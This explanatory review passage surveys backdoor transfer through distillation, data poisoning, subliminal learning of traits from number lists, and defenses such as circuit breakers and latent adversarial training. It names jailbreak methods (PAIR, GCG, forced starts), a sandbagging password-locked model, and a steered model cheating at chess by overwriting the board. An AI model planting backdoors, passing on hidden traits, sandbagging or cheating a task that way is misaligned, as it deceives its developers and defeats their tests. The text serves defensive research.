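A student that refuses when it sees a trigger may have learned to respond to that particular string or to any strange string, and the success rate is the same in both cases. Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited or Learned?*, distinguished the two by also testing six control strings, meaningless pairs of letters similar to the two-letter trigger.

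Let $A$ be the share of prompts a model refuses when they contain the trigger, and $C_j$ the share it refuses when they contain control string $j$ instead. The model's selectivity is:

$$S = A - \frac{1}{6}\sum_{j=1}^{6} C_j$$

In one experiment, the Qwen teachers refused 96% of prompts with the trigger and 51% of prompts with a control string, so their selectivity was $0.96 - 0.51 = 0.45$. Their students refused 16% and 19%, a selectivity of $-0.03$, so they did not distinguish the trigger from the control string.

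However, the students were not quite back to normal, because they also refused 12% of unmodified prompts, while their teachers refused 2%. Part of the backdoor seems to have turned into over-refusal.

Sumit and colleagues ran the experiment on three model families, with teachers of 3 to 4 billion parameters and students of 0.5 to 1 billion. The students matched both the teachers' text and their next-token distributions on 3,000 prompts. Unlike in the experiments of Mansurov and colleagues, 150 of these prompts contained the trigger, either at a random place or at the end. The researchers also trained students on the same prompts without any teacher, using human-written answers for the ordinary prompts and the planted refusal for the triggered ones. The table gives average selectivity over three runs:

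| Family and trigger position | Teacher | Distilled student | Student without a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, random | 0.450 | −0.026 | −0.012 |
| Llama, random | 0.612 | 0.190 | 0.030 |
| Gemma, random | 0.858 | 0.537 | 0.098 |
| Qwen, end | 0.005 | 0.513 | 0.013 |
| Llama, end | 0.294 | 0.910 | 0.886 |
| Gemma, end | 0.866 | 0.805 | 0.771 |

When the trigger appeared at random places, all nine students were less selective than their teachers, though not all for the same reason. The Qwen students had barely learned the backdoor. The Gemma students still refused 79% of triggered prompts, but their refusal rate on prompts with control strings rose from 14% to 26%, so their backdoor was broader than the teachers'.

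With the trigger at the end, the Qwen teachers refused 99.5% of triggered prompts and 99.0% of prompts with a control string. They were refusing after any odd ending, which can't be detected from the success rate on triggered prompts alone. Their students acquired a more precise backdoor, still refusing 95% of triggered prompts but only 44% of the controls.

### When the data is the source

In Llama and Gemma students trained without a teacher, 150 poisoned examples with the trigger at the end were enough to create a backdoor nearly as selective as the one in the distilled students. A clean teacher would not have protected these students if an attacker had supplied both the prompts and the answers. The Qwen students learned almost nothing from the poisoned examples alone, so their backdoor depended on the teacher. They were also the smallest students, but the model families differ in too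 many other ways to attribute the result to size.

Sumit and colleagues also trained some students on the teacher's text without its distributions. For Qwen with the trigger at the end, these students refused 62% of triggered prompts, compared with about 10% for students without a teacher and 95% for fully distilled ones. Mansurov and colleagues found that the backdoor did not transfer through text. The results differ because Sumit and colleagues' training prompts sometimes included the trigger, so the text contained the teacher's refusals.

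Oddly, the students without a teacher were trained on those refusals too. Their training data differed only in the answers to the 2,850 ordinary prompts, which came from people rather than the teacher. Sumit and colleagues suggest that a student can more easily fit text from a model of its own family, which may leave it more capacity to learn from the few poisoned examples.

When none of the prompts contained the trigger, the selectivity of Sumit and colleagues' distilled students was within 0.004 of zero in every family. This seems to conflict with Mansurov and colleagues' results, where refusal rates reached 46.0% with rare triggers that the students had never seen. The difference may be due to scoring, because Sumit and colleagues counted only responses that began with the exact planted refusal, and Mansurov and colleagues found that this kind of test misses students that refuse in other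 words. Mansurov and colleagues also used no control strings, so some of their students may have been reacting to any unusual insertion. Scoring both sets of students by meaning, with controls, would probably resolve the conflict.

The data also determined where in a prompt the trigger worked. When the trigger appeared in the middle, Gemma teachers trained with it at the end still refused 44% to 89% of prompts, depending on the run, but their students refused only 10% to 14%. With the trigger at the end, the students refused 85% to 88%. Students trained without a teacher had the same limitation. A tester who put the trigger only in the middle would have wrongly concluded that distillation had nearly removed the backdoor.

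Poisoned distillation data can give a student a backdoor even when its teacher is clean. *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation* (2025) describes an attack on image classifiers that adds manipulated images containing a trigger to this data. The clean teacher assigns these images to the class the attacker wants, so the student learns from its predictions to associate the trigger with that class. The attack worked with 10% of the data poisoned.

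A student can also appear to have inherited a backdoor when the trigger itself causes the errors. Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Transferring Backdoors between Large Language Models by Knowledge Distillation*, found that ordinary triggers in a text classifier fell from 100% success in the teacher to below 20% in the students. Triggers they had optimized to survive distillation mostly kept success rates of 60% or more. But the optimized triggers also worked when the teacher was clean, so at least some of their success came from words that mislead classifiers in general. Wang and Zhao (2025), in *BackWeak*, raise the same objection to earlier work on images. Researchers can correct for this by testing the trigger on a clean model and counting only the increase above that model's success rate.

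### A small poisoned teacher

In the experiments described so far, the teacher was usually the larger model. Zhao, Gan and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking PEFT Limitations*, instead used BERT, a small language model from 2018, as the teacher for four much larger models. The tasks were mostly text classification, such as deciding whether a film review is positive.

Large models can be hard to poison when developers tune them lightly, here mainly with a method called LoRA, which changes only a small number of parameters. In tests on film reviews, poisoned data alone gave lightly tuned models backdoors that worked 36% to 80% of the time on average, depending on the type of trigger. Adding the poisoned teacher raised those averages to between 91% and 99%, while accuracy on normal reviews fell by no more than about two points.

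The students learned from three things at once:

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{data}} + \beta\,\|F_s - F_t\|^2 + \gamma\,\|H_s - H_t\|^2$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the labels in the poisoned dataset. The second pulls the student's scores for each label, $F_s$, toward the teacher's, $F_t$. The third does the same for their final hidden states, $H_s$ and $H_t$, after an extra layer has given the teacher's vectors the same length as the student's. Removing terms shows how much each contributed to the attack success rate of one student, Meta's OPT:

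| Training signal | Film reviews | Product reviews | News topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned data only | 15.7% | 28.1% | 73.1% |
| Data and hidden states | 14.1% | 27.9% | 70.6% |
| Data and scores | 72.3% | 34.1% | 92.1% |
| Data, scores and hidden states | 94.9% | 98.8% | 94.1% |

The top row is equivalent to a student trained without a teacher, so differences from it measure the teacher's contribution. Matching the teacher's scores helped the attack a lot on film reviews but hardly at all on product reviews, where the attack became reliable only when the student also matched the teacher's hidden states. Matching the hidden states without the scores didn't help.

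This is the best available evidence that a weak model can help plant a backdoor in a strong one, but it does not show that weak labels can do so. The students trained directly on triggered examples and had access to far more of the teacher than its labels. Zhao, Gan and colleagues also assume that the victim has handed the whole training process to the attacker. A developer who uses a downloaded model to label a trusted set of prompts is much safer. An attacker who can tune every parameter does not need the teacher, since attacks on OPT then succeeded nearly 100% of the time in most cases with poisoned data alone.

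### A small clean teacher

The same method can also remove backdoors. In *Unlearning Backdoor Attacks for LLMs with Weak-to-Strong Knowledge Distillation*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2024) used a clean BERT model as the teacher for large models that attackers had poisoned. They trained BERT on clean data for the task, then lightly tuned the large model on the same data while pulling its scores and hidden states toward BERT's.

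Light tuning on clean data did little on its own. In a film review task, a Llama 3 backdoor triggered by a rare string still worked 99.78% of the time afterwards. Adding the clean teacher reduced this to 2.20%, while accuracy fell only from 96.05% to 95.83%. The repaired model also misclassified about 4% of normal reviews, so the remaining 2.20% may be ordinary mistakes. The backdoor's success rate fell from 99.78% to 6.27% in Vicuna and from 92.85% to 7.04% in Qwen2.5. The method also worked on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and on a summarization task, where the rate fell from 95.62% to 0.19%.

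The backdoor was less reliable when the trigger was a type of sentence structure and the task was sorting news by topic. It still worked 37.6% of the time in Llama 3 and 46.8% in Vicuna, down from about 95% in both.

Matching the teacher's hidden states weakened the backdoor far more than matching its scores. With a sentence as the trigger, training on clean data alone left Llama 3's backdoor with a 99.9% success rate. Matching the teacher's scores as well reduced this to 84.3%, while matching its hidden states instead reduced it to 5.4%. This may be because the clean data contains no triggers. A poisoned model already gives nearly the right scores on clean inputs, so matching the teacher's scores changes little. Matching hidden states forces the model to rebuild the vector from which it computes its answer, which may break the link between the trigger and that answer. Zhao, Wu and colleagues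 did not test this explanation.

The defense requires a teacher and a dataset that are both known to be clean, and access to the large model's parameters. It also needs a small model that can do the task. BERT can classify film reviews about as well as a large model, but no small model can do everything a modern chatbot does. Pulling a chatbot's hidden states toward those of a much weaker model could damage its other abilities, and tests on single tasks would not reveal that damage.

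### Auditing a student

Sumit and colleagues recommend comparing teacher and student directly, because neither model's backdoor can be inferred from the other's. Together with the lessons from the other experiments, an audit for a suspected trigger would go roughly like this:

1. Give the teacher and the student the same prompts in three versions: with the trigger, with similar control strings and with nothing added.
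2. Repeat the test with the trigger at several positions.
3. Judge responses by their meaning, since students often paraphrase.
4. Try the trigger on a clean model, in case it misleads models that have no backdoor.
5. Train another student on the same data without the teacher. If it has the backdoor too, replacing the teacher will not help.

Testing any step requires a trigger, which a developer who receives a poisoned model will rarely have. The alternative is to look for signs of tampering in the training data. These signs can appear only in the labels if the attacker changed nothing else.

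Dey and Islam studied how to do this for the label attack on images. A simple check asks whether an image's label agrees with those of the images most similar to it:

$$d(i) = \frac{\text{number of the } k \text{ nearest images with a different label}}{k}$$

With $k = 20$, an image labeled "cat" scores 0.75 and looks suspicious if 15 of its 20 nearest neighbors are labeled "dog". The score depends on how similarity is measured. Many defenses use the hidden states of a model trained on the suspect labels, but that training has already moved the mislabeled images closer to the class the attacker wanted.

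Dey and Islam measured how often the check scored a wrongly labeled image higher than a correctly labeled one. Guessing would give 50%. For an attack that made the model mistake dogs for cats, the figure was about 55% when the check used the poisoned model's hidden states. It was about 97% when the check used hidden states from DINOv2, a public vision model that had never seen any of the labels. The obvious counterpart for weakly supervised language models would be to compare prompts using the student's hidden states from before it trained on the supervisor's labels. Nobody seems to have tried this against a backdoored supervisor.

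Finding more of the bad labels did not always produce a safer model. On the dog-to-cat attack, the well-known method Confident Learning ranked the labels better than Dey and Islam's preferred check, but the model retrained on the data it kept was 2.6 times as vulnerable. Past a certain point, removing more of the changed labels stopped helping. Dey and Islam therefore judge an audit by retraining the model on the remaining data and testing the trigger again. By that standard, their preferred check removed the backdoor completely for one pair of classes but left about a quarter of the attack's success for the three harder pairs. That check was the first to fail when they gave the attacker access to the defender's code.

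## How traits pass through unrelated training data

An audit of training data can only find problems visible in the data, so it can miss subliminal learning, in which a student model takes on a trait of its teacher from data with no apparent connection to that trait, such as lists of numbers. Cloud and colleagues first reported this in 2025. Most experiments since then have used ordinary distillation between two copies of the same model, so they are only indirect evidence about weak supervision in the narrow sense.

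### A preference for cats, learned from numbers

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, set out the procedure, which later studies mostly follow:

1. Give a chat model a system prompt, a hidden instruction, that says it loves cats. This is the teacher.
2. Have the teacher continue thousands of short lists of three-digit numbers.
3. Throw out every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
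4. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats.
5. Ask this student for its favorite animal.

The student often answers with cats. Cloud and colleagues also used misaligned teachers, which had broadly harmful tendencies. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) report in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* that these teachers' students picked up the misalignment from numbers, code or written reasoning.

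Transfer is uneven across traits. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports transfer in all eight new tasks tested, but in summarization, a preference for whales transferred nearly 100% of the time while a preference for giraffes never did.

### Why numbers can carry a preference

A model uses the same parameters to continue a list of numbers and to name its favorite animal. Training that changes its favorite animal therefore tends to slightly change the numbers it generates, and a student model that learns to reproduce those numbers may also pick up some of the new preference.

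A toy model has only two parameters, $a$ and $b$, which both start at zero. Its tendency to say "cat" is $a$, and its tendency to continue a list with a 7 is $a + b$. Training the teacher to say "cat" raises $a$ to 1, so its tendency to write a 7 also rises to 1. The student starts from the same zeros and is trained only to match the teacher's tendency to write a 7. Gradient descent changes $a$ and $b$ equally until they add up to 1, which leaves both at 0.5. The student now has half of the teacher's tendency to say "cat". A student whose tendency to write a 7 depended on $b$ and a third parameter could have matched the teacher without changing $a$.

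The same argument works for large models, at least for small changes. Let $\varepsilon\Delta$ be the change in parameters that gave the teacher its trait, and let the matrix $J$ describe how the model's outputs on the unrelated data respond to each parameter. The teacher's outputs on that data then differ from the student's by about $\varepsilon J\Delta$. One gradient step to reduce the squared difference, with learning rate $\eta$, changes the student's parameters by $\delta = \eta\varepsilon J^{\top}J\Delta$. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is:

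$$\delta^{\top}\Delta = \eta\varepsilon\,\|J\Delta\|^2 \ge 0$$

So the student moves partly in the teacher's direction unless the trait had no effect on the unrelated outputs. Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov (2026) point out in *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* that this movement helps strengthen the trait, because the same direction strengthened it in the teacher. The rest of the step could still counteract this effect. If the student had started from different parameters, its $J$ would differ from the teacher's, and the overlap could be negative.

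*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) notes that this guarantee covers only the first training step. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested what happens over a whole training run. Their teacher and student networks started from the same parameters, and each had ten outputs for recognizing handwritten digits and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. They trained the teacher to recognize digits and the student only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. The student then recognized 55% of real digits, compared with about 10% for guessing.

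The student's training steps were only slightly aligned with the direction that improves digit recognition. The average cosine was 0.0075, where 1 would be perfect alignment. When Kitkana and Arora removed this alignment from every step, accuracy fell to 10%, although the student matched the extra outputs as well as before. The tiny bias toward digit recognition in each step had added up over thousands of noise images.

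The derivation assumes that the teacher's parameters have changed, but a teacher with a system prompt has the same parameters as the student. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) help explain this case in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. They found that the prompt acts much like a steering vector, a fixed vector added to the model's hidden states. A small change to the parameters can have the same effect, and the student can learn that change. The students learned a similar vector, and undoing their change along it removed more than half of the acquired preference. For four of the 16 animals, the vector could not produce a preference, and the preferences for those four also failed to transfer.

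### Backdoors and cheating

In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether more complex traits can pass on in this way. They fine-tuned a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer in French when a prompt included a female name and in English otherwise. They then had this teacher continue lists of numbers. They dropped answers that the original model would also have given and kept the half of the rest most typical of the teacher, about 90,000 lists. Finally, they trained a fresh copy of the original model to match the teacher's next-token distributions on these lists, restricted to tokens that occur in lists of numbers.

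Over three runs, the students answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names, compared with 95.5% for their teachers. The students' rate varied a lot between runs, from 15.0% to 38.8%. They never answered in French on prompts with male names or no name, so they had learned when to use French and had not just become more likely to use it. The male names serve the same purpose here as control strings in a backdoor audit. The students also answered in French on 20.2% of prompts with female names that were absent from the teacher's training.

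In a second experiment, the teacher was a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model playing chess against a program that it could beat only by cheating, for example by overwriting the state of the board. Dubiński and colleagues added a steering vector that made the teacher cheat, and it won 90.6% of its games. Three students then learned to match the steered teacher's next-token distributions on 100,000 lists of numbers. On average, they attempted to cheat in 58.3% of episodes and won 43.2%. The original model attempted to cheat in 10.9% of episodes, and students of an unsteered teacher, or of teachers with random steering vectors, did so in at most 7.3%, so training on numbers does not by itself cause cheating. Each student played only 64 episodes, so each rate is uncertain by about 12 percentage points either way, but the difference is far larger.

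A single steering vector does not seem to explain everything that passes from teacher to student. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher model to count letters, then trained a student on the teacher's answers to unrelated instructions. The student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 59.8%. The best steering vector they trained directly on the counting task reached only 48.8%. When the count was higher than any in the vector's training data, accuracy was 11.1% for the student and zero with the vector.

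### What makes transfer stronger

Dubiński and colleagues often got more transfer by training the student on the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely next tokens, excluding any that their filter did not allow. With sampled text alone, the French backdoor needed 4.5 million lists, 50 times as many, and peaked at 17.0% before falling to 8.5% by the end of training. This supports the suspicion that refusal backdoors did not transfer through sampled text in smaller experiments partly because there was too little text.

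The choice of trainable parameters also affected transfer. The main French experiment applied low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a light form of tuning, only to the attention layers. When the researchers also applied LoRA of the same size to the other layers, the rate of French answers never exceeded 1.0%. The same change reduced letter-counting accuracy from 59.8% to 44.1%. Developers do not normally restrict training to the attention layers, so 23.5% is not an estimate of how often transfer would happen in practice. However, real distillation datasets are larger and more varied, which could make transfer stronger.

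An informal forum experiment with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had a different result. Its teacher was supposed to talk about owls only when a prompt began with the word "mango". Students trained on its answers to ordinary instructions, after a filter had removed words related to owls, became somewhat more likely to name owls as their favorite animal. But they did so without the trigger, and "mango" seemed to make that answer less likely. The teacher had also sometimes mentioned owls without the trigger, so the students may have learned a general preference for owls. In the French experiment, by contrast, the teachers never used French without a female name.

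A backdoor that loses its trigger is easier to find, and the experimenters suggested training students on a suspect model's outputs as a way to detect hidden behavior. That would work poorly for backdoors like the French one, which kept its trigger.

### Is it an artifact of low-rank training?

LoRA replaces a frozen weight matrix $W_0$ with:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

LoRA training changes only the narrow matrices $B$ and $A$. The rank $r$ limits how many independent directions the change can have, and $\alpha$ sets its scale. Nief and colleagues found that transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks, such as 8 for cats and 64 for eagles, and disappeared when they trained all the parameters. They concluded that subliminal learning is an artifact of LoRA.

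Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, traced part of this pattern to the use of one learning rate for every rank, when low ranks need a higher one. After they tuned the rate for each rank, transfer was strongest at rank 1 and declined steadily as rank increased. With 25,800 lists of numbers, the student named cats 87% of the time at rank 1 and 3% with full fine-tuning. But with 500,000 different lists, the preference transferred strongly at every rank and under full fine-tuning. Repeating a small set of lists increased transfer much less than adding new ones.

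The claim that the effect depends on LoRA therefore looks wrong, although Nief and colleagues were right that it is fragile. They also showed that it depends heavily on the system prompt. In one test, a student model gave wolves as its answer 50.4% of the time under the system prompt used in its training and 12.9% with no system prompt. A safety test that uses a different system prompt could miss an inherited trait.

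Feng and colleagues also found that penalties that keep a student's parameters close to their starting values strengthened transfer in most of their tests, which is a problem for developers who use them. The drift penalty in direct preference optimization also strengthened transfer. The researchers suggest that such constraints favor simple changes, and that learning a preference for cats may be a simpler way to fit the lists than memorizing thousands of numbers. Le and colleagues found that keeping hidden states close to their starting values improved reward models' performance on new data. Nobody seems to have checked whether constraining hidden states this way also strengthens subliminal learning.

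### Different starts and sizes

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, October 2026) used small models without chat training to test which properties models must share for the effect to occur. Transfer occurred without LoRA, and between models that differed in starting parameters, pretraining data, size or architecture. The table shows the results for students trained on lists of numbers. A run counts as a clear success if the student gave the target animal a higher probability than every control student did.

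| Teacher and student | Clear successes | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same start, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different start, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different start and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

Transfer therefore does not require a shared starting point, but it was usually tiny between different models. The strongest results for Pythia often required so much training that the students became worse at ordinary language modeling.

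Some of the signal was in how often the teacher used each number. Tang and colleagues made artificial lists that kept only these frequencies, and the lists still produced 40% to 92% of the same-model transfer in Pythia and 5% to 36% in OLMo. Numbers seem to have different associations in different models, which would help explain why transfer between models is weak. In *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) shifted models' favorite animals without a teacher. They trained the models on random numbers and left selected numbers out of the training loss. The numbers that worked best differed even between models trained the same way with different random seeds.

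### A small teacher and a larger student

A small supervisor and a larger student have different numbers of parameters, so they cannot start from the same ones. The simple derivation therefore does not apply to most weak-to-strong training. The evidence from bigger models is also mostly reassuring. Cloud and colleagues found that a preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Dubiński and colleagues found no transfer of letter counting from Qwen to a Nemotron model, which scored 9.5% after training on the skilled teacher's answers and 9.3% after training on an ordinary teacher's. Feng and colleagues found only weak transfer between different base models.

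Tang and colleagues' experiments with full distributions are more worrying. The student wrote its own text, and the teacher supplied next-token probabilities for it. A 160-million-parameter Pythia model passed a preference for bears to every larger Pythia model up to 2.8 billion parameters, but acquired little from any of them as their student. Transfer was stronger from small models to large ones, which is the direction weak supervision uses.

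Comparisons between versions of these models saved during pretraining support the same conclusion. Teachers saved at step 2,000 passed the preference to students saved much later, but later teachers passed almost none of it to students saved at step 2,000. A teacher apparently does not need to be very capable to pass on a trait, but a student needs a certain amount of pretraining to pick one up.

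However, much of this signal was visible in the teacher's probabilities, which covered animal names even though the students' text never mentioned the target animal. When Tang and colleagues used only the teacher's most likely tokens and removed animal names from the loss, almost nothing passed from the 160-million-parameter model to one with 410 million. Some transfer remained when teacher and student were the same model. A developer who filters the text but trains on the teacher's full probability distributions could miss most of the problem, though filtering the distributions as well might catch it.

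Filtering is harder for a trait as broad as misalignment, which has no short list of words to remove. Askin and colleagues trained students with 7 to 14 billion parameters on text the students wrote themselves in response to harmless prompts. A misaligned teacher of the same size only scored the students' tokens. The students still became misaligned, more so than students trained on the teacher's own answers. Changing the data affected how much misalignment passed on, but the teacher largely determined where it appeared. Developers therefore need to test the teacher as well as check the data for harmful content. The newer methods that train a large model on feedback from a pair of small models also let the large model write the text, so they may need the same precaution.

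Labels have less room for hidden information than text does. A choice between two answers carries at most one bit, while a list of ten three-digit numbers can carry about 100. But choices can still carry a preference. In a method by Aden-Ali and colleagues that Feng and colleagues also tested, a teacher scores existing pairs of answers by how much a system prompt $s$ about owls shifts it toward the preferred answer $r^{+}$ over the rejected answer $r^{-}$:

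$$w = \log\frac{\pi(r^{+} \mid p, s)}{\pi(r^{-} \mid p, s)} - \log\frac{\pi(r^{+} \mid p)}{\pi(r^{-} \mid p)}$$

Here $p$ is the user's prompt and $\pi$ gives the teacher's probabilities. A student trained only on the highest-scoring pairs can acquire the preference for owls, even though the teacher wrote none of the text. Feng and colleagues used the same 1-billion-parameter model as teacher and student, and deliberately favored pairs that fit the trait. A small supervisor that labels every pair as well as it can would probably pass on much less of the trait, but no experiment has measured how much a larger student acquires from such labels alone.

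## Safety training on internal representations

In most of the training described so far, developers judge only what a model writes, so its hidden states can change in any way that fits those judgments. This helps explain why unrelated traits can pass from teacher to student and why refusals can depend on the first words of an answer. Another kind of safety training applies the loss directly to the hidden states.

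The argument for it starts from what successful attacks have in common. A user can ask how to make a poison in plain English, in Zulu or in code, but if the attack works, the model ends up writing much the same instructions. Its hidden states while it writes them may then be much the same too. Let $h(x, y)$ be the hidden states of a model that is writing the harmful answer $y$ to a plain request $x$, and let $a(x)$ be a disguised version of the request. The hope is that:

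$$h(a(x), y) \approx h(x, y) \quad \text{for every attack } a \text{ that works}$$

If so, developers who train on a few examples of harmful text could block attacks they have never seen.

This would suit weak supervision well, because a weak supervisor that cannot read a request written in code might still recognize a recipe for poison in plain English. However, none of the experiments below was designed to test this with a less capable supervisor and a ceiling model for comparison. Language models wrote most of the training examples on request, so most of the evidence at best concerns weak supervision in the wide sense.

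### Circuit breakers

The best-known method comes from Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*. It needs one set of harmful texts and one of harmless texts. For the harmful set, a model without safety training wrote short requests and answers in many categories of harm. The harmless set contained ordinary conversations and requests that only sound dangerous, plus some refusals for models that already refuse. Each training step goes as follows:

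1. Feed a harmful text to a frozen copy of the original model and to the model in training. Record their hidden states at two layers, $h_s$ and $h'_s$.
2. Do the same with a harmless text to get $h_r$ and $h'_r$.
3. Compute the loss below and update the model in training.

$$\mathcal{L} = c_s \max\big(0, \cos(h_s, h'_s)\big) + c_r \,\| h_r - h'_r \|$$

The first term lowers the cosine to 0, making the hidden states on harmful text orthogonal to their original direction. The second term keeps the hidden states on harmless text from changing, much like the ANCHOR penalty for reward models. At step $t$ of $T$, the weights are $c_s = \alpha(1 - t/2T)$ and $c_r = \alpha t/2T$, so training starts with all the weight on the first term and ends with equal weights.

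After training, the model usually produces incoherent text when it starts to give a harmful answer. If a model already refuses well, a harmful request puts it in the hidden states that lead to a refusal, and those are the wrong ones to change. Zou and colleagues therefore deleted the requests from some training examples and kept only the harmful answers.

Training took 150 steps with batches of 16, so it used at most 2,400 harmful texts, and 20 minutes on one processor. None of the attacks in the test appeared in the training data. The table gives attack success rates for some of them:

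| Attack | Mistral 7B, before | After | Llama 3 8B, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 57.8% | 4.9% | 12.4% | 1.2% |
| Prompt rewritten repeatedly by a model (PAIR) | 69.5% | 23.3% | 18.7% | 7.5% |
| Optimized string added to the prompt (GCG) | 88.7% | 11.2% | 44.5% | 2.5% |
| Translation into six languages | 34.1% | 7.3% | 19.3% | 3.5% |
| Forced start to the answer | 95.0% | 4.9% | 84.9% | 3.3% |
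| Optimized input vectors | 92.1% | 15.7% | 80.4% | 9.6% |
| Average, all ten conditions | 76.7% | 9.8% | 38.1% | 3.8% |

GCG succeeded only 7.8% of the time against a Mistral model that other researchers had trained specifically to resist it, but PAIR succeeded 59.9% of the time and forced starts 46.9%. Training on one attack had not carried over well to others, while training on harmful content did. However, the settings for training on harmful content were chosen with the help of fixed attack prompts from the same benchmark, HarmBench, so the attacks were not completely new to the researchers.

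Scores on MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability, fell by less than 1%. On 500 harmless requests that real users had sent to ChatGPT, the refusal rate rose from 2.0% to 3.4% for Mistral and from 2.2% to 6.2% (11 refusals to 31) for Llama.

The method transferred less completely to new kinds of harm than to new attacks. Zou and colleagues trained a separate model on each of six categories of harm and tested every model on all six. The models did best on the category they were trained on, and those trained on a narrow category such as cybercrime generalized less than those trained on a broad one such as illegal activities. The method may therefore not prevent harmful outputs about poisons if the supervisor never labels any text about them.

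The training seems to change the model as intended. When Zou and colleagues forced the trained Llama to start an answer with the first words of a drug recipe, its hidden states moved away from the original model's before it had generated any words of its own. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) reports that a fixed edit to the hidden states recovered 99% of the ability that a password-locked model had been trained to hide. After circuit-breaker training, the same edit recovered none, apparently because the later layers disrupted the states again on every pass.

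Stronger attacks have defeated defenses that train on internal representations. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) reports that attackers publicly broke circuit breakers within hours of their release. *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (2024) describes later attacks that defeated both circuit breakers and latent adversarial training. Some of these attacks optimize the input vectors directly, which a user of a commercial chatbot cannot do. Zou and colleagues had called this kind of attack an unrealistically strong test.

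### Latent adversarial training

Circuit breakers change the hidden states that a model produces on known harmful text. Latent adversarial training instead searches for changes to the hidden states that would make the model misbehave, then trains the model to behave well in spite of them. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) argue in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* that failures are hard to find by searching the enormous space of possible prompts. A model's hidden states describe what matters in a prompt more compactly, so the same failures may be easier to find there.

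Split the model into early layers $f$, which turn a prompt $x$ into hidden states, and later layers $g$, which turn these into an answer. With $y$ as the desired answer and $\ell$ as the usual training loss, the objective is:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon}\ \ell\big(g(f(x) + \delta),\, y\big)$$

The inner search finds the change $\delta$, no larger than $\epsilon$, that does the most damage. The outer step adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to undo that damage.

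A simplified case shows how this training could help. Suppose the model refuses whenever $w \cdot h > 0$, where $h$ is a hidden state and $w$ is a fixed vector of length 1. The worst change of size $\epsilon$ points directly against $w$ and lowers the score to $w \cdot h - \epsilon$. If the score is 2 and $\epsilon$ is 3, the worst case is $-1$ and the model complies, so training continues until the score exceeds 3. After that, any attack that shifts the hidden state by less than 3 fails, whatever the prompt's wording. Real networks have no such guarantee, because the search may miss the worst change and a new attack may shift the hidden state by more than $\epsilon$.

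Casper and colleagues first tested the method on an image classifier, with 18 types of attack absent from its training. They scored each method by its best trade-offs between accuracy on normal images and accuracy under attack. Latent training improved this score 68% more than ordinary adversarial training, which changes the pixels. For recognizing text about injuries, the advantage was only about 1%. They also found that ordinary adversarial training made some image models more vulnerable to other attacks, and that in some settings both kinds of training strengthened a language model's backdoors.

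Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, gave the search a specific target. Each training example has a harmful request $x$, a refusal $y$ and a harmful answer $\tilde{y}$. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) writes the objective in one line:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon}\ \Big[\ell\big(g(f(x)+\delta),\, y\big) - \ell\big(g(f(x)+\delta),\, \tilde{y}\big)\Big]$$

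The training method searches for a change to the model's hidden states that makes the refusal unlikely and the harmful answer likely. Sheshadri and colleagues changed the hidden states at four layers, and only at the positions of the prompt. Each search took 16 small steps, and they then updated the model four times against the result, for 500 training steps in all.

Their refusals came from Llama 2 and their harmful answers from Zephyr, both with 7 billion parameters. Llama 2 is less capable than Llama 3 8B, one of the models they trained, so this comes close to weak supervision in the narrow sense, but without a ceiling model to show what better refusals would have achieved. The training data again contained none of the attacks used for testing. For Llama 3 8B, the attack success rates were:

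| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | With adversarial training added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Forced start | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| AutoPrompt (optimized string) | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| GCG with many examples of compliance | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

On average, the rate fell from 19.6% to 6.0% with refusal training and to 1.8% with adversarial training added. About three quarters of the improvement came from refusal training, which made refusals more likely and harmful answers less likely. The last column also combines changes to the hidden states with changes to the input vectors, so it does not isolate the effect of changing the hidden states.

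The full method lowered accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 63.8% to 61.3%. Compliance with harmless requests written in the style of the harmful ones fell only from 100% to 99.8%. Sheshadri and colleagues still found successful jailbreaks, including one that presented a request for weapon instructions as a question about history.

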